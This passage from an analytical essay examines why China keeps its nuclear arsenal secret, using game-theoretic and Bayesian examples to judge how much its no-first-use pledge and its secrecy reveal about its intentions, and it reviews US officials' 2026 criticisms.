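Chinese experts maintain that the purpose of the arsenal has stayed the same while the threat has grown. Li distinguishes an arms race for world dominance from one in which each side adds weapons because it feels less safe. China's promise not to join an arms race covers only the first kind, so China remains free to build more missiles if American defences threaten its ability to retaliate. Niu (2025), in *Nuclear Weapons and China's National Security*, reports that leading Chinese experts explained the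 build-up to Americans at an unofficial meeting in Shanghai in March 2024. They said that when China added weapons slowly, the United States could always offset them by improving its ability to destroy them, so China had expanded its arsenal in one leap to secure its ability to retaliate once and for all. They added that even with 1,500 warheads, China would be unable to disarm the United States. They are probably right about that, but their argument relies on a figure for the size of the arsenal.

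Fu also argued that "you can't expect China to be both transparent in doctrine and transparent in numbers." This has some merit, because a state that promises not to strike first depends on its ability to strike back, which secrecy helps to protect. Oliker, Stärk and colleagues (2023) observe in *Truth or Dare* that almost all states mix transparency and ambiguity in their deterrence strategies. Still, Fu's trade-off is justified only if publishing the numbers would put Chinese forces at risk.

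### Strategic questions and technical ones

Wu attributes the third premise to holism, a habit in Chinese philosophy of looking at a problem as a whole. In this view, if governments resolve an issue at the strategic level, the details will resolve themselves or stop being a problem. Chinese scholars regard mutual trust as the strategic issue and nuclear transparency as a detail, so they think trust must come first. Western negotiators tend to start with practical measures and hope that trust will follow. Wu finds that the Chinese approach produces nothing as long as the strategic dispute is stuck, while the Western approach may leave that dispute unresolved or even harden it.

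The history of contacts between Chinese and American nuclear laboratories supports the Chinese view. In the 1980s and 1990s, China let American visitors into almost all its nuclear weapons research and development facilities and onto its test sites, knowing that some of them were intelligence officers. Wu attributes this openness to the two countries trusting each other fairly well at the time. Then in 1999 the Cox Report, by a committee of the US Congress, accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the exchanges stopped. Niu writes that China was willing to resume them if Washington would agree that they had been legal and useful to both sides, but that Washington has been reluctant. China's arsenal was much smaller in those years than it is now, so the size of the force cannot be the only reason for Chinese secrecy. However, visits to laboratories and test sites would not have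 shown an attacker where China's missiles were based.

The Soviet Union and the United States took technical steps without waiting for trust. They set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. According to Wu's study, the Soviet side supplied no data about its own forces in the two countries' first talks on limiting strategic weapons, so the negotiators worked from American figures and used American code names for Soviet missiles. When an American general displayed a map of Soviet missile sites, the Soviet general Nikolai Ogarkov took him aside and asked him not to do it again, because the civilians in the Soviet delegation had no authority to see such information. The next agreement included a simple exchange of data, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles provided for detailed inspections.

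Wu concludes from this history that good transparency and verification measures can matter more than the cuts they accompany. But Wu also concludes that arms control basically results from an easing of tensions rather than causing it, although an agreement can then improve relations further. The history does at least show that two hostile governments can agree on modest technical measures while their main dispute continues.

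The main reply in Wu's *Keeping Pace with the Times* (2025) is that China was never in the Soviet Union's position. Each superpower feared that the other was about to strike, and that fear could have started a war neither wanted, so hotlines and launch notifications helped both. Wu explains that China, as the weaker party, had a different experience. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to bring it into the 1963 treaty against most nuclear tests before it had a bomb. When China signed the comprehensive test ban in 1996, it had carried out 45 tests and the United States 1,050, and the treaty preserved that gap in testing experience. Chinese officials came to see arms control as a tool that strong states use to hold China back. Wu treats the result as a separate arms control tradition, which puts military capability and secrecy ahead of reassurance and risk reduction.

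Niu reports that some Chinese experts go further and compare risk reduction to a seat belt, which would let the United States feel safer while behaving recklessly toward China. Beijing would rather discuss the "root cause" of the danger, Niu says. The worry has some basis, since people who feel protected do sometimes take more risks, but a conflict would harm China too.

Wu argues that China should revise this tradition, learning from the Cold War and the war in Ukraine that nuclear powers share an interest in avoiding nuclear war. Wu also wants Washington to show restraint in its offensive and defensive weapons and accept mutual vulnerability, meaning that neither country can protect itself from the other's retaliation. Rust (2025) makes the same request in *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* Critics say this would reward China's build-up, but Rust replies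 that the two countries are already mutually vulnerable.

Wu expects Chinese strategists to accept risk reduction only once they trust their forces to survive a first strike, so the strategic question that has to come first is largely whether China's weapons would survive. China's response to chemical weapons inspections fits this reading, since those inspections could not help anyone destroy its nuclear deterrent. According to Wu's chapter, China was wary of on-site inspections when governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, but its government and companies welcomed inspectors once the treaty was in place. The US Senate, which had to approve the treaty, added restrictions on inspections.

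### How secrecy protects a small force

In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, Wu (2013) asks what deterred an attack on China, which had no dependable ability to retaliate by the standards that American analysts applied to the Soviet Union. Wu's answer is "first-strike uncertainty", the attacker's doubt that it could destroy every weapon. McGeorge Bundy, a former US national security adviser, wrote that a safe first strike would need a kill rate very near 100 percent. That is hard to achieve. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition made 1,460 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles, and Wu notes that there was no evidence that they destroyed a single mobile launcher.

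Secrecy about the number of weapons adds to an attacker's doubt that it can destroy them all. Hui Zhang, a Chinese nuclear specialist at Harvard, called this "quantitative ambiguity" in *A Discussion of China's Nuclear Transparency Options* and wrote that China relied on it. He described the Chinese force of the early 2000s as having perhaps 400 warheads but only about 20 missiles that could reach the United States. These missiles sat in silos, could take up to three hours to fuel and probably had their warheads stored separately.

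A simplified example shows how much this can help. Suppose an attacker knows that the defender has exactly 20 launchers, has located them all, and has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that no launcher survives is then 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent.

Now suppose the attacker thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the defender has a few more launchers hidden. It cannot hit launchers it has not found, so it escapes retaliation only if they do not exist. By not disclosing whether it has them, the defender halves the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation, from 36 percent to 18 percent.

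With 400 launchers, the chance that none survives is 0.95⁴⁰⁰, or roughly one in a billion. Doubt about hidden launchers would also halve this chance, but the difference between one in a billion and one in two billion would not change any leader's decision about whether to attack. The table repeats the calculation for a more capable attacker, who has a 0.99 probability of destroying each known launcher.

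| Chance that no launcher survives | Attacker sure of the total | Attacker sees a 50% chance of hidden launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 launchers, 95% destroyed | 36% | 18% |
| 20 launchers, 99% destroyed | 82% | 41% |
| 400 launchers, 95% destroyed | about 1 in 800 million | about 1 in 1.6 billion |
| 400 launchers, 99% destroyed | 1.8% | 0.9% |

In a real attack, the strikes on different launchers would not be independent. An attacker might cut the communications of the whole force at once. If the chance of that were 1 percent, the attacker would have at least a 1 percent chance of escaping retaliation, however many launchers there were. Hidden launchers would lose contact too, so keeping the total secret would not solve this problem. Missile defence makes secrecy somewhat more useful. In the 95 percent case, about 20 of the 400 launchers survive on average, and an attacker might hope to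 shoot down their missiles. Even then, a few hidden launchers would add only a few missiles to those of the 20 survivors.

The example also shows that secrecy about the total is most valuable to a state whose weapons the attacker has already found. If the defender really had five launchers that the attacker had not found, it could announce its total of 25 and keep the locations of those five secret. An attacker who believed the announcement would know that it could not destroy every launcher.

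One objection to the fourth premise is that Britain and France have smaller arsenals than China and for years published figures about them. Wu answers that both keep at least one submarine at sea that is too quiet for an attacker to find. China could not build such submarines when Wu wrote, and it did not usually keep its land-based missiles on alert. The United States and Russia could be open because they had so many weapons. Chinese scholars add that transparency favours strong countries, since it exposes the weaknesses of weaker ones.

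In 2020 Fu placed China in the same category as Britain and France, but said it lacked their strong allies. He would not say whether its arsenal was larger or smaller than theirs. Chinese officials had earlier been more open. Arms Control Wonk (2005), a specialist blog, noted that after an official statement the previous April, Chinese scholars were describing the arsenal as the smallest of the five recognised nuclear powers, which meant that China had fewer weapons than Britain.

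### From hidden numbers to hidden locations

Zhang and Li both expected China to need less secrecy about its numbers as its forces improved. In a 2003 essay that Wu's chapter summarises, Li predicted that the survival of China's weapons would come to depend on geographical ambiguity, meaning that an attacker might know how many weapons China had but not where they were. Zhang expected mobile missiles and submarines to bring about the same change, so that China could worry less about revealing the size of its arsenal.

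The toy example supports their reasoning. Suppose again that the attacker knows there are exactly 20 launchers, but the launchers now move around and the attacker has a 0.7 probability of finding each one. Its probability of destroying each launcher is then 0.7 × 0.95, or 0.665, and its probability of destroying all 20 is 0.665²⁰, about one in 3,500. Hiding the locations protects the force far better than hiding the number did, as long as no new satellite or sensor lets the attacker find many launchers at once.

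China had little geographical ambiguity a decade after Li's essay. According to Wu's 2013 article, its mobile missiles normally stayed underground in peacetime and could fire only from sites that crews had surveyed in advance. A launch unit for one type, the DF-21, needed six service vehicles, which made it easier to spot. Wu also wrote that China's silos could not be seen on Google Earth. In 2025, Wu cited commercial satellite images of 320 new silos and reports that Chinese missile submarines had begun continuous patrols.

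So Li and Zhang were right that hiding the number would matter less, but partly for a reason they did not give. China has become better at hiding some of its weapons, and it has also built far more of them, many at publicly known locations. Wu's 2013 article lists four ways for a state to be sure of retaliating, and one is to own so many weapons that losing any particular one is unimportant. Silos add further uncertainty because an attacker may not know which ones contain missiles. If China announced that it had 100 missiles for its 320 new silos, the attacker would still have to strike all 320 unless it knew which ones were loaded.

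The predicted increase in openness has not followed. Wu reports that Chinese nuclear specialists still worry about American missile defences and improvements in American weapons for destroying missiles on the ground. Those worries are fair reasons to hide submarines and mobile launchers, but weaker reasons to hide the size of the arsenal. A published total might help Washington decide how many interceptors to buy, but the Pentagon can already use its own estimates for that.

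### What Chinese scholars would disclose

Wu's chapter sorts information by what an enemy could do with it. The exact number and locations of China's weapons could help an enemy plan a disarming strike. The precise range and accuracy of its missiles would help an enemy plan a war, and details of their trajectory and guidance would help it design countermeasures. A rough total would not be enough for a disarming strike. Disclosing the names and flight tests of new missiles helps China by showing what it could do in retaliation.

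Wu therefore recommended that China publish a white paper on its nuclear forces giving an upper limit, "no more than 300 or 500" warheads. The paper would also say that China had stopped making fissile material for weapons, that it had no tactical nuclear weapons, and that its short-range ballistic missiles were not nuclear. Wu also recommended that China announce most strategic missile tests, usually afterwards, and give the missile type, the approximate launch and landing sites, and the result.

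The toy example supports Wu's case for publishing a rough total, provided that the announced limit is higher than the real number. If a defender with 20 launchers announced "no more than 30", an attacker that had found all 20 still couldn't be sure that none were left. If the defender announced "no more than 20", the attacker would know it had found them all. With hundreds of launchers this hardly matters, so the military case for publishing a rough total is stronger today than when Wu made it.

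A published limit would have caused China political problems, however. The current estimate of 620 warheads is above both of Wu's figures, so China would have had to announce a higher limit or break the old one. This may explain Beijing's silence better than fear of attack does, though Chinese officials give only the military reason. Numbers can also reveal intentions, since a government that raised its limit from 300 to 1,000 would show that its plans had changed.

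Wu argued in 2013 that uncertainty is stabilising because each side tends to overestimate the other's ability to retaliate, but the overestimates that secrecy allows can also persuade a rival to build more weapons. Around that time, when the usual estimate of China's arsenal was about 240 warheads, a Georgetown University team suggested that it might have 3,000, and a retired Russian general, Viktor Yesin, proposed 1,600 to 1,800. Fan called these estimates "hilarious" and said that no serious official believed them. An official total would have made the high figures easier to dismiss.

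Other Chinese scholars want more disclosure, but they don't ask for numbers or for locations that an attacker could target. Fan, whose proposal Wu quotes, suggested a white paper explaining why China's nuclear commitments are credible and which outside developments would affect the growth of its forces. That would supply the explanation missing from the official documents of 2025 and 2026. Niu thinks China should go beyond "transparency of intention and policy" by publishing a regularly updated white paper. It could state that the new silos do not mean a shift to launch on warning, which means firing missiles when sensors detect an attack, before the enemy's warheads land.

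Some Chinese secrecy protects nothing. Yang Chengjun, another scholar in Wu's survey, thinks excessive secrecy reflects a lack of confidence. Wu mostly blames habit and bureaucracy. When Wu wrote, the headquarters of the missile force had no public address and was not on any map, although several foreign leaders had visited it. Chinese law limits top-secret classification to 30 years, but most documents stay secret after their term expires because no agency has an interest in releasing them. Wu proposes a separate military office whose only job would be to publish information, first for Chinese taxpayers and then for foreigners.

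## The reply that a declaration costs little and cannot be checked

Western officials and scholars discount China's no-first-use pledge for three reasons. Leaders can change their intentions faster than their forces. A government with aggressive plans would make the same pledge as a peaceful one. And a government that hides its forces gives others reason to suspect its plans. Critics often treat these arguments as one, although a reader could accept one and reject the other two.

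### Minds that change faster than forces

According to Wu, most Western scholars think armed forces seldom change dramatically in a short time, whereas "intentions or policy can change very quickly, and intentions may be deceptive at times." Wu cites only one article for this, which Brendan Mulvaney published in the Chinese journal *Contemporary International Relations* in 2005. Chinese authors replied in the journal's next two issues. Two of them, Wu Xiaoming and Xu Weidi, suggested that a country's emphasis on intentions or capabilities reflects how strong it is and which intentions it wants to display. If so, both the Chinese and the American positions are partly self-serving.

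Mulvaney's argument is about how fast China's pledge and its arsenal could each change. It is therefore consistent with China's record, even though the pledge has stayed the same since 1964 and the estimated stockpile has more than doubled since 2015. A Chinese leader could abandon the pledge in one meeting, and satellites would have nothing to photograph. A force able to destroy most American nuclear weapons in a first strike would take China years to build, and other governments would see some of the work. The United States also has to order submarines and missiles now that will be in service for decades, when China will have leaders whose intentions Xi cannot disclose.

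Some capabilities can change quickly too. In a speech that the American delegation circulated as *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said the United States had non-deployed nuclear capacity that the president could call on. A country can load stored warheads onto existing missiles without building anything or changing the size of its total stockpile. By the FAS estimate, 586 of China's 620 warheads are in storage. So Mulvaney's argument is a better case for disclosing things that change slowly, such as missile silos, stocks of plutonium and the planned size of the force, than for disclosing a single warhead total.

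### A promise that a hostile state would also make

Even a government that never changes its mind may not have meant its pledge in the first place. Economists call a statement cheap talk when making it, whether it is true or false, does not itself leave the speaker worse off. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that how much a listener can learn from cheap talk depends on how far the speaker's interests differ from the listener's.

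Suppose a country needs between 0 and 100 air-defence batteries. The country knows the number, but the ally supplying the batteries considers every number equally likely. The ally wants to send exactly what the country needs, while the country wants ten more. Each side's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the difference between the number sent and the number it prefers. If the ally trusted exact requests, the country would always ask for ten more than it needed, so the ally cannot trust them.

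The ally can still learn something from a vaguer message. The country says "few" if it needs fewer than 30 batteries and "many" if it needs more, and the ally sends 15 or 65, the middle of each range. A country that needs 20 wants 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it honestly says "few". But if the country wanted at least 25 more batteries than it needed, the ally would learn nothing even from these vaguer requests.

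A government that plans to exploit a rival's trust wants as much of it as it can get, so it will make any statement that a trustworthy government would make, if making it requires no sacrifice. James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because war harms both sides, two rational governments should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. One reason they fail is that each knows its own strength and resolve better than the other does, and has an incentive to misrepresent them.

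China has incentives to exaggerate its restraint, so that the United States builds fewer weapons, and to exaggerate its forces' ability to survive an attack. American officials therefore have reason to discount both claims.

A rising power has an especially strong incentive to appear restrained. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) explains that a hostile state whose power is growing does best to cooperate while its rivals can still stop its rise. In the early 2000s China had done little to challenge the American-led order, but some American observers argued that even a hostile China would have behaved that way, since cooperation protected its economic growth. China therefore could not reassure them through cooperation alone.

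By the same reasoning, restraint should become more convincing as a country grows stronger. In 1964 China had just tested its first bomb and could not have gained much from using nuclear weapons first. With 1,000 warheads, China would be giving up more useful threats, for example in a war over Taiwan. Keeping quiet about nuclear weapons in a crisis that was going badly would then be a sacrifice, even though repeating the pledge would still not be.

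### Signals that would cost a liar something

Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). A signal gets its meaning from convention, like the words of a treaty or a diplomatic note, and a dishonest government can send it as easily as an honest one. An index is something observers treat as evidence in itself because they believe it is linked to the state's capabilities or intentions. China's NFU statement is a signal, while keeping warheads away from missiles is an index, because a missile without a warhead cannot be used in a surprise nuclear attack.

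Governments can fake an index once they know that others rely on it. A state could store some warheads where satellites will detect them and hide others near its missiles.

Later writers replaced Jervis's distinction with a test of cost. A costly signal is an act that a state with hostile plans would find too expensive or too constraining to copy. Yoder stresses that the signal has to be costly for a dishonest sender but may cost an honest one nothing. A government can tie its hands, for instance by publicly making a commitment that it would suffer for breaking. It can also sink costs, bearing them up front whether or not anyone tests its word.

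Andrew Kydd applied this to reassurance in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). A trustworthy state should choose a gesture small enough that it can safely make it but large enough that an untrustworthy state would not. Kydd's main example is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that he would unilaterally cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops. A leader who planned to invade Western Europe would have wanted to keep those troops.

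China has sent at least one signal of this kind, by accepting a real risk to its ability to retaliate. Mount (2024) explains in *No First Use Can Still Help to Reduce US-China Nuclear Risks* that for decades each Chinese missile base kept its warheads at a central site. Before a strike, regiments would have had to hand them out to launch units, which would then have attached them to missiles. This took time and made the warheads easier to destroy. Many mobile units still work this way from day to day, but the United States believes that China now keeps part of its force at higher readiness, which has weakened the signal even though the pledge has not changed.

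### How far each kind of evidence should move an observer

A calculation with made-up numbers shows the difference between a pledge and a restraint that requires sacrifice. Suppose an observer is 70 percent confident that a state is restrained, meaning that it would never use nuclear weapons first. Out of 100 states that look like this one, the observer expects 70 to be restrained and 30 unrestrained. Suppose also that all 70 restrained states would make a no-first-use (NFU) pledge, and so would 27 of the 30 unrestrained ones.

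Of the 97 states that would make the pledge, 70 are restrained, so hearing it should raise the observer's confidence that the state is restrained to 70/97, or about 72 percent. Suppose the observer then sees the state accept a restraint, such as separate storage of warheads, that all 70 restrained states would accept but only 6 of the 30 unrestrained ones would. Confidence should then rise to 70/76, or about 92 percent.

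The general rule is Bayes' theorem. If R means that the state is restrained and E is the evidence, then

P(R | E) = P(E | R) × P(R) / [P(E | R) × P(R) + P(E | not R) × P(not R)].

The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely a restrained state is to produce it than an unrestrained one. That ratio is 100 to 90 for the pledge and 100 to 20 for the visible restraint. If unrestrained states decide separately whether to make the pledge and whether to show restraint, the pledge raises the confidence of an observer who has already seen the restraint by less than one percentage point.

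With these numbers, the observer would learn far more if a state withdrew the pledge than if it repeated it. Every restrained state in the example pledges, so a state that refused would have to be unrestrained. In reality, Britain and France have never promised NFU, and few people conclude they are planning a surprise attack. But if China dropped a promise it had repeated for more than 60 years, other governments would have good reason to worry.

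The assumption that every restrained state would accept the visible restraint is optimistic. Yoder points out that most reassuring gestures also harm honest states. A country that cuts its forces is more exposed to its rival and to third parties, so a peaceful government may decide that the gesture is too risky. Suppose only 28 of the 70 restrained states would accept separate storage because the other 42 feared a first strike. Seeing separate storage would then raise confidence that a state is restrained from 70 percent to 82 percent (28/34). Not seeing it would lower confidence only to 64 percent (42/66), because so many restrained states would also have refused. If China moves more warheads onto missiles because it fears American strikes, the change is weaker evidence of aggression than it looks.

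Too few states have made a no-first-use (NFU) pledge for anyone to measure what share of hostile states would make one. Talmadge, Michelini and Narang (2024), in *When Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, studied how adversaries reacted to the pledges of the Soviet Union, China and India. They conclude that adversaries believe such a pledge only when relations are already fairly friendly, or when the state's forces could not strike the adversary first anyway. In a summary for a University of Oslo seminar, Talmadge concluded that a credible pledge is therefore almost by definition unnecessary.

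This finding is about what adversaries believe, and they can be wrong to dismiss a pledge. Governments that assume the worst will dismiss honest pledges along with dishonest ones. American critics of NFU also apply this standard to their own country. Defense One's *The Dangers of Nuclear Virtue Signaling* (2021), an opinion article against an American pledge, argues that rhetoric cannot fundamentally change an adversary's behaviour.

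### Reading secrecy as evidence

In June 2005 the US defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, said of China's military spending to an audience in Singapore, "Since no nation threatens China, one must wonder: Why this growing investment?" RUSI's *The PLA's Path Toward Transparency* reproduces the passage. Rumsfeld treated an unexplained build-up as a clue to its purpose, an inference that relies on the assumption that no nation threatens China. Chinese planners would not accept that assumption, and if it is false, fear could explain the spending.

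The Obama administration was more careful in its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, saying that the lack of transparency about China's nuclear programmes and the strategy behind them "raises questions about China's future strategic intentions" (quoted in the Jamestown Foundation's *The U.S.-China Strategic Security Relationship and the Nuclear Posture Review Report*). According to *A Chinese Perspective on the Nuclear Posture Review* (Yao, 2010), the review also treated China as a partner for international cooperation. The first Trump administration repeated the concern about transparency in its 2018 review, while acknowledging that China's declaratory policy had not changed. Both administrations therefore questioned China's intentions because they could not see its programmes, although China regards its intentions as already disclosed.

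According to Wu, the most common criticism of China's position is that China must be hiding a huge nuclear programme, because it would be willing to show its posture if that posture were as unthreatening as its leaders claim. Wu rejects this as speculation and notes that China has produced too little nuclear material for an arsenal of thousands of weapons.

Suppose, in the same example, that 27 of the 30 unrestrained states would keep their forces secret. If only 21 of the 70 restrained states would do so, secrecy should lower an observer's confidence that a state is restrained from 70 percent to 44 percent. If 56 of the 70 would, confidence should fall only to 67 percent. The strength of the inference therefore depends on how common secrecy is among peaceful states in China's position, and there are several reasons to think it is common.

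One reason China resists transparency is fear for the survival of its small force. A study by the American political scientist Oriana Skylar Mastro of more than 100 authoritative Chinese sources supports what she calls the vulnerability hypothesis, that rising powers resist transparency because they feel exposed. The Chinese writers she studied saw the United States as dangerous because it was declining. They also thought that openness would give an opponent operational advantages and that only strong states could use openness to deter.

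Another motive for secrecy is embarrassment. Kardon (2010), in *China's Emerging Debate on Military Transparency*, suggests that China preferred parades and scripted exercises partly because more realistic tests might fail in public. Outside observers cannot tell from secrecy alone whether a government is hiding weak forces or strong ones.

A third explanation for Chinese secrecy is habit. Wu traces it to the decades after 1949, when the country faced severe threats and officials thought it safer to classify too much than too little. They have often hidden things from Chinese citizens that foreigners could already see. The destroyer *Guangzhou*, which entered service in 2004, opened to the Russian public in 2007, three years before the Chinese public could go aboard. Secrecy of this kind is weak evidence that China plans to deceive Washington.

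China may also lack the sort of explanation Americans want. According to Wu, Western planners begin with a likely enemy's capabilities and intentions, while Chinese planners ask where China might be vulnerable and often have no particular enemy in mind. In 1986, when China and the United States were close to being allies, China began the 863 Plan, a national programme of high-technology research inspired by President Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. China developed the technology because it feared falling behind, so an American who asked which enemy it was for would have got no useful answer.

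Secrecy also leaves foreigners with little information, and they make mistakes. In 2014 the Chinese scholar Chu Shulong called for China to improve the deterrent capability of its missiles and nuclear weapons as much as possible. Wu writes that English-language media reported this as a demand to "maximally increase" that capability and took it as a call for more warheads. Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, sees widening gaps in perception, more than deliberate strategy, as the main influence on the nuclear relationship today.

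Some of these explanations become weaker as China's arsenal grows, because secrecy about numbers protects a large arsenal less than a small one. China's silence therefore becomes somewhat more suspicious, though habit and a closed political system could still explain it whatever the arsenal's size.

### The American position in 2026

The current US administration states the case more harshly than earlier ones. In his February speech, DiNanno said that China's arsenal had "no limits, no transparency, no declarations, and no controls". China does declare its policy, but the remark makes sense if he meant the kind of declarations treaties require, which give numbers and locations. He called China's white paper on arms control insufficient and said Beijing continued to deny the evidence of its new missile silos. He also said China's claim to have the world's most consistent nuclear policy might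 once have been true but no longer was. Beijing bases that claim on the wording of its pledge, while DiNanno was judging the policy by China's weapons.

DiNanno also explained why Washington distrusts promises that nobody can enforce. In 1991 the American and Soviet presidents announced parallel cuts in shorter-range nuclear weapons without a treaty, and in 1992 Russian president Boris Yeltsin reinforced the Soviet promises. In DiNanno's account, the United States kept its word and Russia did not. He then accused China of secretly conducting a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020, contrary to its public moratorium. China denies this, Newsday reported. If the accusation is true, China's other nuclear promises are less credible, but DiNanno's speech contained no data that outsiders could examine.

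His colleague Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that China claims to want to avoid an arms race but provides "essentially no transparency to verify that statement". He went further in April in *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference* (2026), calling the build-up "mysterious and opaque" and saying it could be interpreted as an attempt to drive an arms race. That is one of several interpretations, and the opacity alone gives no reason to prefer it.

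Yeaw's complaint about China's "endpoint" is stronger. He told the Conference on Disarmament in February that China might reach parity within four or five years, according to Newsday. DiNanno said only that China was on track to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The American stockpile is about 3,700, so parity would require far more warheads than DiNanno's minimum, unless Yeaw meant parity in a narrower sense. Beijing could correct an inflated forecast by publishing its planned total, but until it does, American officials can choose the estimate that suits them.

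Yeaw told the NPT conference that the administration had also sent Russia and China detailed proposals on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing, and that both had shown some willingness to discuss them. He wanted the nuclear-weapon states to present their national reports in person and answer questions. The conference ended without an agreed document (Perry World House, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026).

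In October CNN reported that American and Chinese officials had discussed visits to each other's nuclear sites. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) describes the Trump administration as pushing for the visits, but CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) reports that China raised the idea first. The Chinese news site Guancha adds that the talks were preliminary and informal and covered test sites as well as laboratories, and that Reuters could not confirm them. Inspectors at a laboratory would learn nothing about when China would use its weapons. Visits to test sites might help settle the dispute over the alleged 2020 explosion.

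### When a warhead count is no better than a pledge

The imitation argument also applies to some of the disclosures that Washington wants. Suppose restrained and unrestrained states facing American missile defences would be equally likely to build 620 warheads. An accurate count of 620 would then leave the observer's confidence at 70 percent, whereas even the pledge raised it slightly.

Seeing a weapon, like hearing a declaration, can leave a state's intentions uncertain. China fired a missile into the Pacific in July 2026, and Perry World House found that the test highlighted the continuing uncertainty about why China is expanding its forces. Yoder gives the South China Sea as a non-nuclear example. China may want the disputed waters for natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping or national identity. Washington has much more to fear from some of these motives than from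 others, but they would all produce similar behaviour.

Some details of an arsenal would show more clearly than its total size whether a state planned to strike first or only to retaliate. Large numbers of accurate missiles on high alert, aimed at an opponent's silos, would be more useful for a first strike than for retaliation. The number of warheads stored away from missiles would also help. But a nervous government would be least willing to publish these details.

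A count is also useful because it shows the most damage a state could do if its intentions turned out to be bad. With a count, outsiders can compare a country's forces with its stated goals, which is the purpose Kardon gives for transparency. That comparison requires both a count and a precise goal, and China publishes neither.

### When words do carry information

In Crawford and Sobel's model, cheap talk becomes informative when the speaker and the listener want similar things. China and the United States both want to avoid a nuclear war that begins by mistake. If China announces a missile test in advance, it has little to gain from lying, so American officers can believe the announcement even though China gives up almost nothing by making it. A no-first-use pledge is harder to believe because a state that secretly planned to strike first would gain from being trusted.

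A statement with no action behind it can also be informative if the state gives something up by making it. Yoder describes a model by Robert Trager in which two states bargain over two issues. A state that admits it cares less about one issue loses its chance of concessions there, so its claim to care about the other becomes more believable. In the 1960s the United States acknowledged that it would not fight over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more convincing. This works less well for reassurance, because a hostile state gains by playing down its interest in the issues its rival cares about.

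A public promise can also constrain a government if breaking it would damage the government's reputation. China's no-first-use (NFU) pledge is somewhat credible for this reason. China has put much diplomatic effort into NFU and urges other nuclear powers to adopt it. If it dropped the pledge in peacetime, it would lose its main claim to be more responsible than those powers, and its neighbours might arm themselves further.

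The consequences of breaking a declaration would matter much less in a war. A leader who believed the government's survival was at stake would not worry much about embarrassment at the United Nations. Domestic opinion may not hold the leader to the declaration either. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished leaders less for breaking reassuring promises than for failing to carry out threats, and others in which it did not punish broken promises at all. Chinese citizens who wanted their government to win a war might even approve of breaking the declaration.

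A declaration is better evidence when it shapes what armed forces build and practise. If officers spend their careers preparing only to retaliate, a sudden order to strike first would require procedures and perhaps equipment that they do not have. Foreigners can observe some of the building and training, and can sometimes read what the armed forces tell their own officers. *The Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, a confidential 2004 manual for China's missile force, reached the libraries of Harvard and George Washington universities. The manual is closer than a white paper to what Jervis calls an index, because its writers did not expect Americans to read it.

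Even so, two specialists read the manual differently. Wu reports that the American scholar Thomas Christensen took phrases such as "nuclear force as a shield for conventional forces" to mean that China might use nuclear threats to coerce opponents. Wu thinks they describe a conventional war in which an enemy threatens China with nuclear weapons and China needs its own to resist.

### The sceptics who distrust weapons as well

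Some realist scholars, who explain world politics mainly through power, think that neither words nor weapons can reveal intentions. An article in the Texas National Security Review that supports an American NFU policy acknowledges that realists would dismiss such pledges as unenforceable cheap talk. John Mearsheimer argued in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that states can never be certain of one another's intentions, so prudent leaders should prepare for what rivals can do. Sebastian Rosato extended the argument in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014–15). He concluded that what a state says, how it is governed, how it arms and how it behaves give rivals little confidence about its present intentions, and even less about its future ones.

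If Rosato is right, China is wrong to think that a declaration can reassure the United States, and the United States is also wrong to infer hostile plans from China's secrecy. Disclosing capabilities would still be worthwhile, but only because others would learn about the capabilities themselves.

Perkovich (2026) considers nuclear intentions extremely difficult to assess accurately because governments tend to make both their words and their deeds ambiguous. He also warns that a government that keeps inflating threats may stop preparing properly for real ones, while one that dismisses threats too easily may stumble into disaster. Officials therefore have to estimate intentions even if they will often be wrong, and they can do so without certainty. In the example above, observing a visible restraint reduced the chance that the state was unrestrained from 30 percent to 8 percent. A defence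 ministry could reasonably spend less on the smaller risk without ignoring it.

Yoder agrees that many of the obstacles Rosato describes exist but argues that reassurance is difficult, not impossible. The receiving state can sometimes make a rival's behaviour more informative. If the United States maintained a limited military hedge against China whatever Beijing said, a hostile China would gain less by pretending to be friendly. Alternatively, the United States could withdraw from a region and see how China behaved with fewer constraints. That would be a more revealing test, but American allies there would suffer if China turned out to be hostile.

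## What the no-first-use pledge covers and whether Chinese forces fit it

China offers its no-first-use (NFU) pledge as the main proof that its intentions are transparent. How much the pledge proves depends on whether its wording makes clear what China has ruled out, and whether China's forces appear consistent with an intention to keep it.

As written, the pledge applies even in an emergency, but it doesn't define "use" or "first". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs clarifies this somewhat in paragraph 13 of its 2026 NPT report. The ministry writes that Chinese nuclear forces keep "a moderate level of alert" in normal times. If the country comes under a nuclear threat, the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, raises the alert level and prepares for a counterstrike. If the country "suffers a nuclear attack", China strikes back.

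### A conventional attack on nuclear forces

The United States could destroy some Chinese nuclear missiles, or the communications that control them, with conventional weapons. Under the pledge's public wording, China could not respond with nuclear weapons, because no one would have used one yet. Paragraph 13 supports this reading, since it reserves the counterstrike for a nuclear attack.

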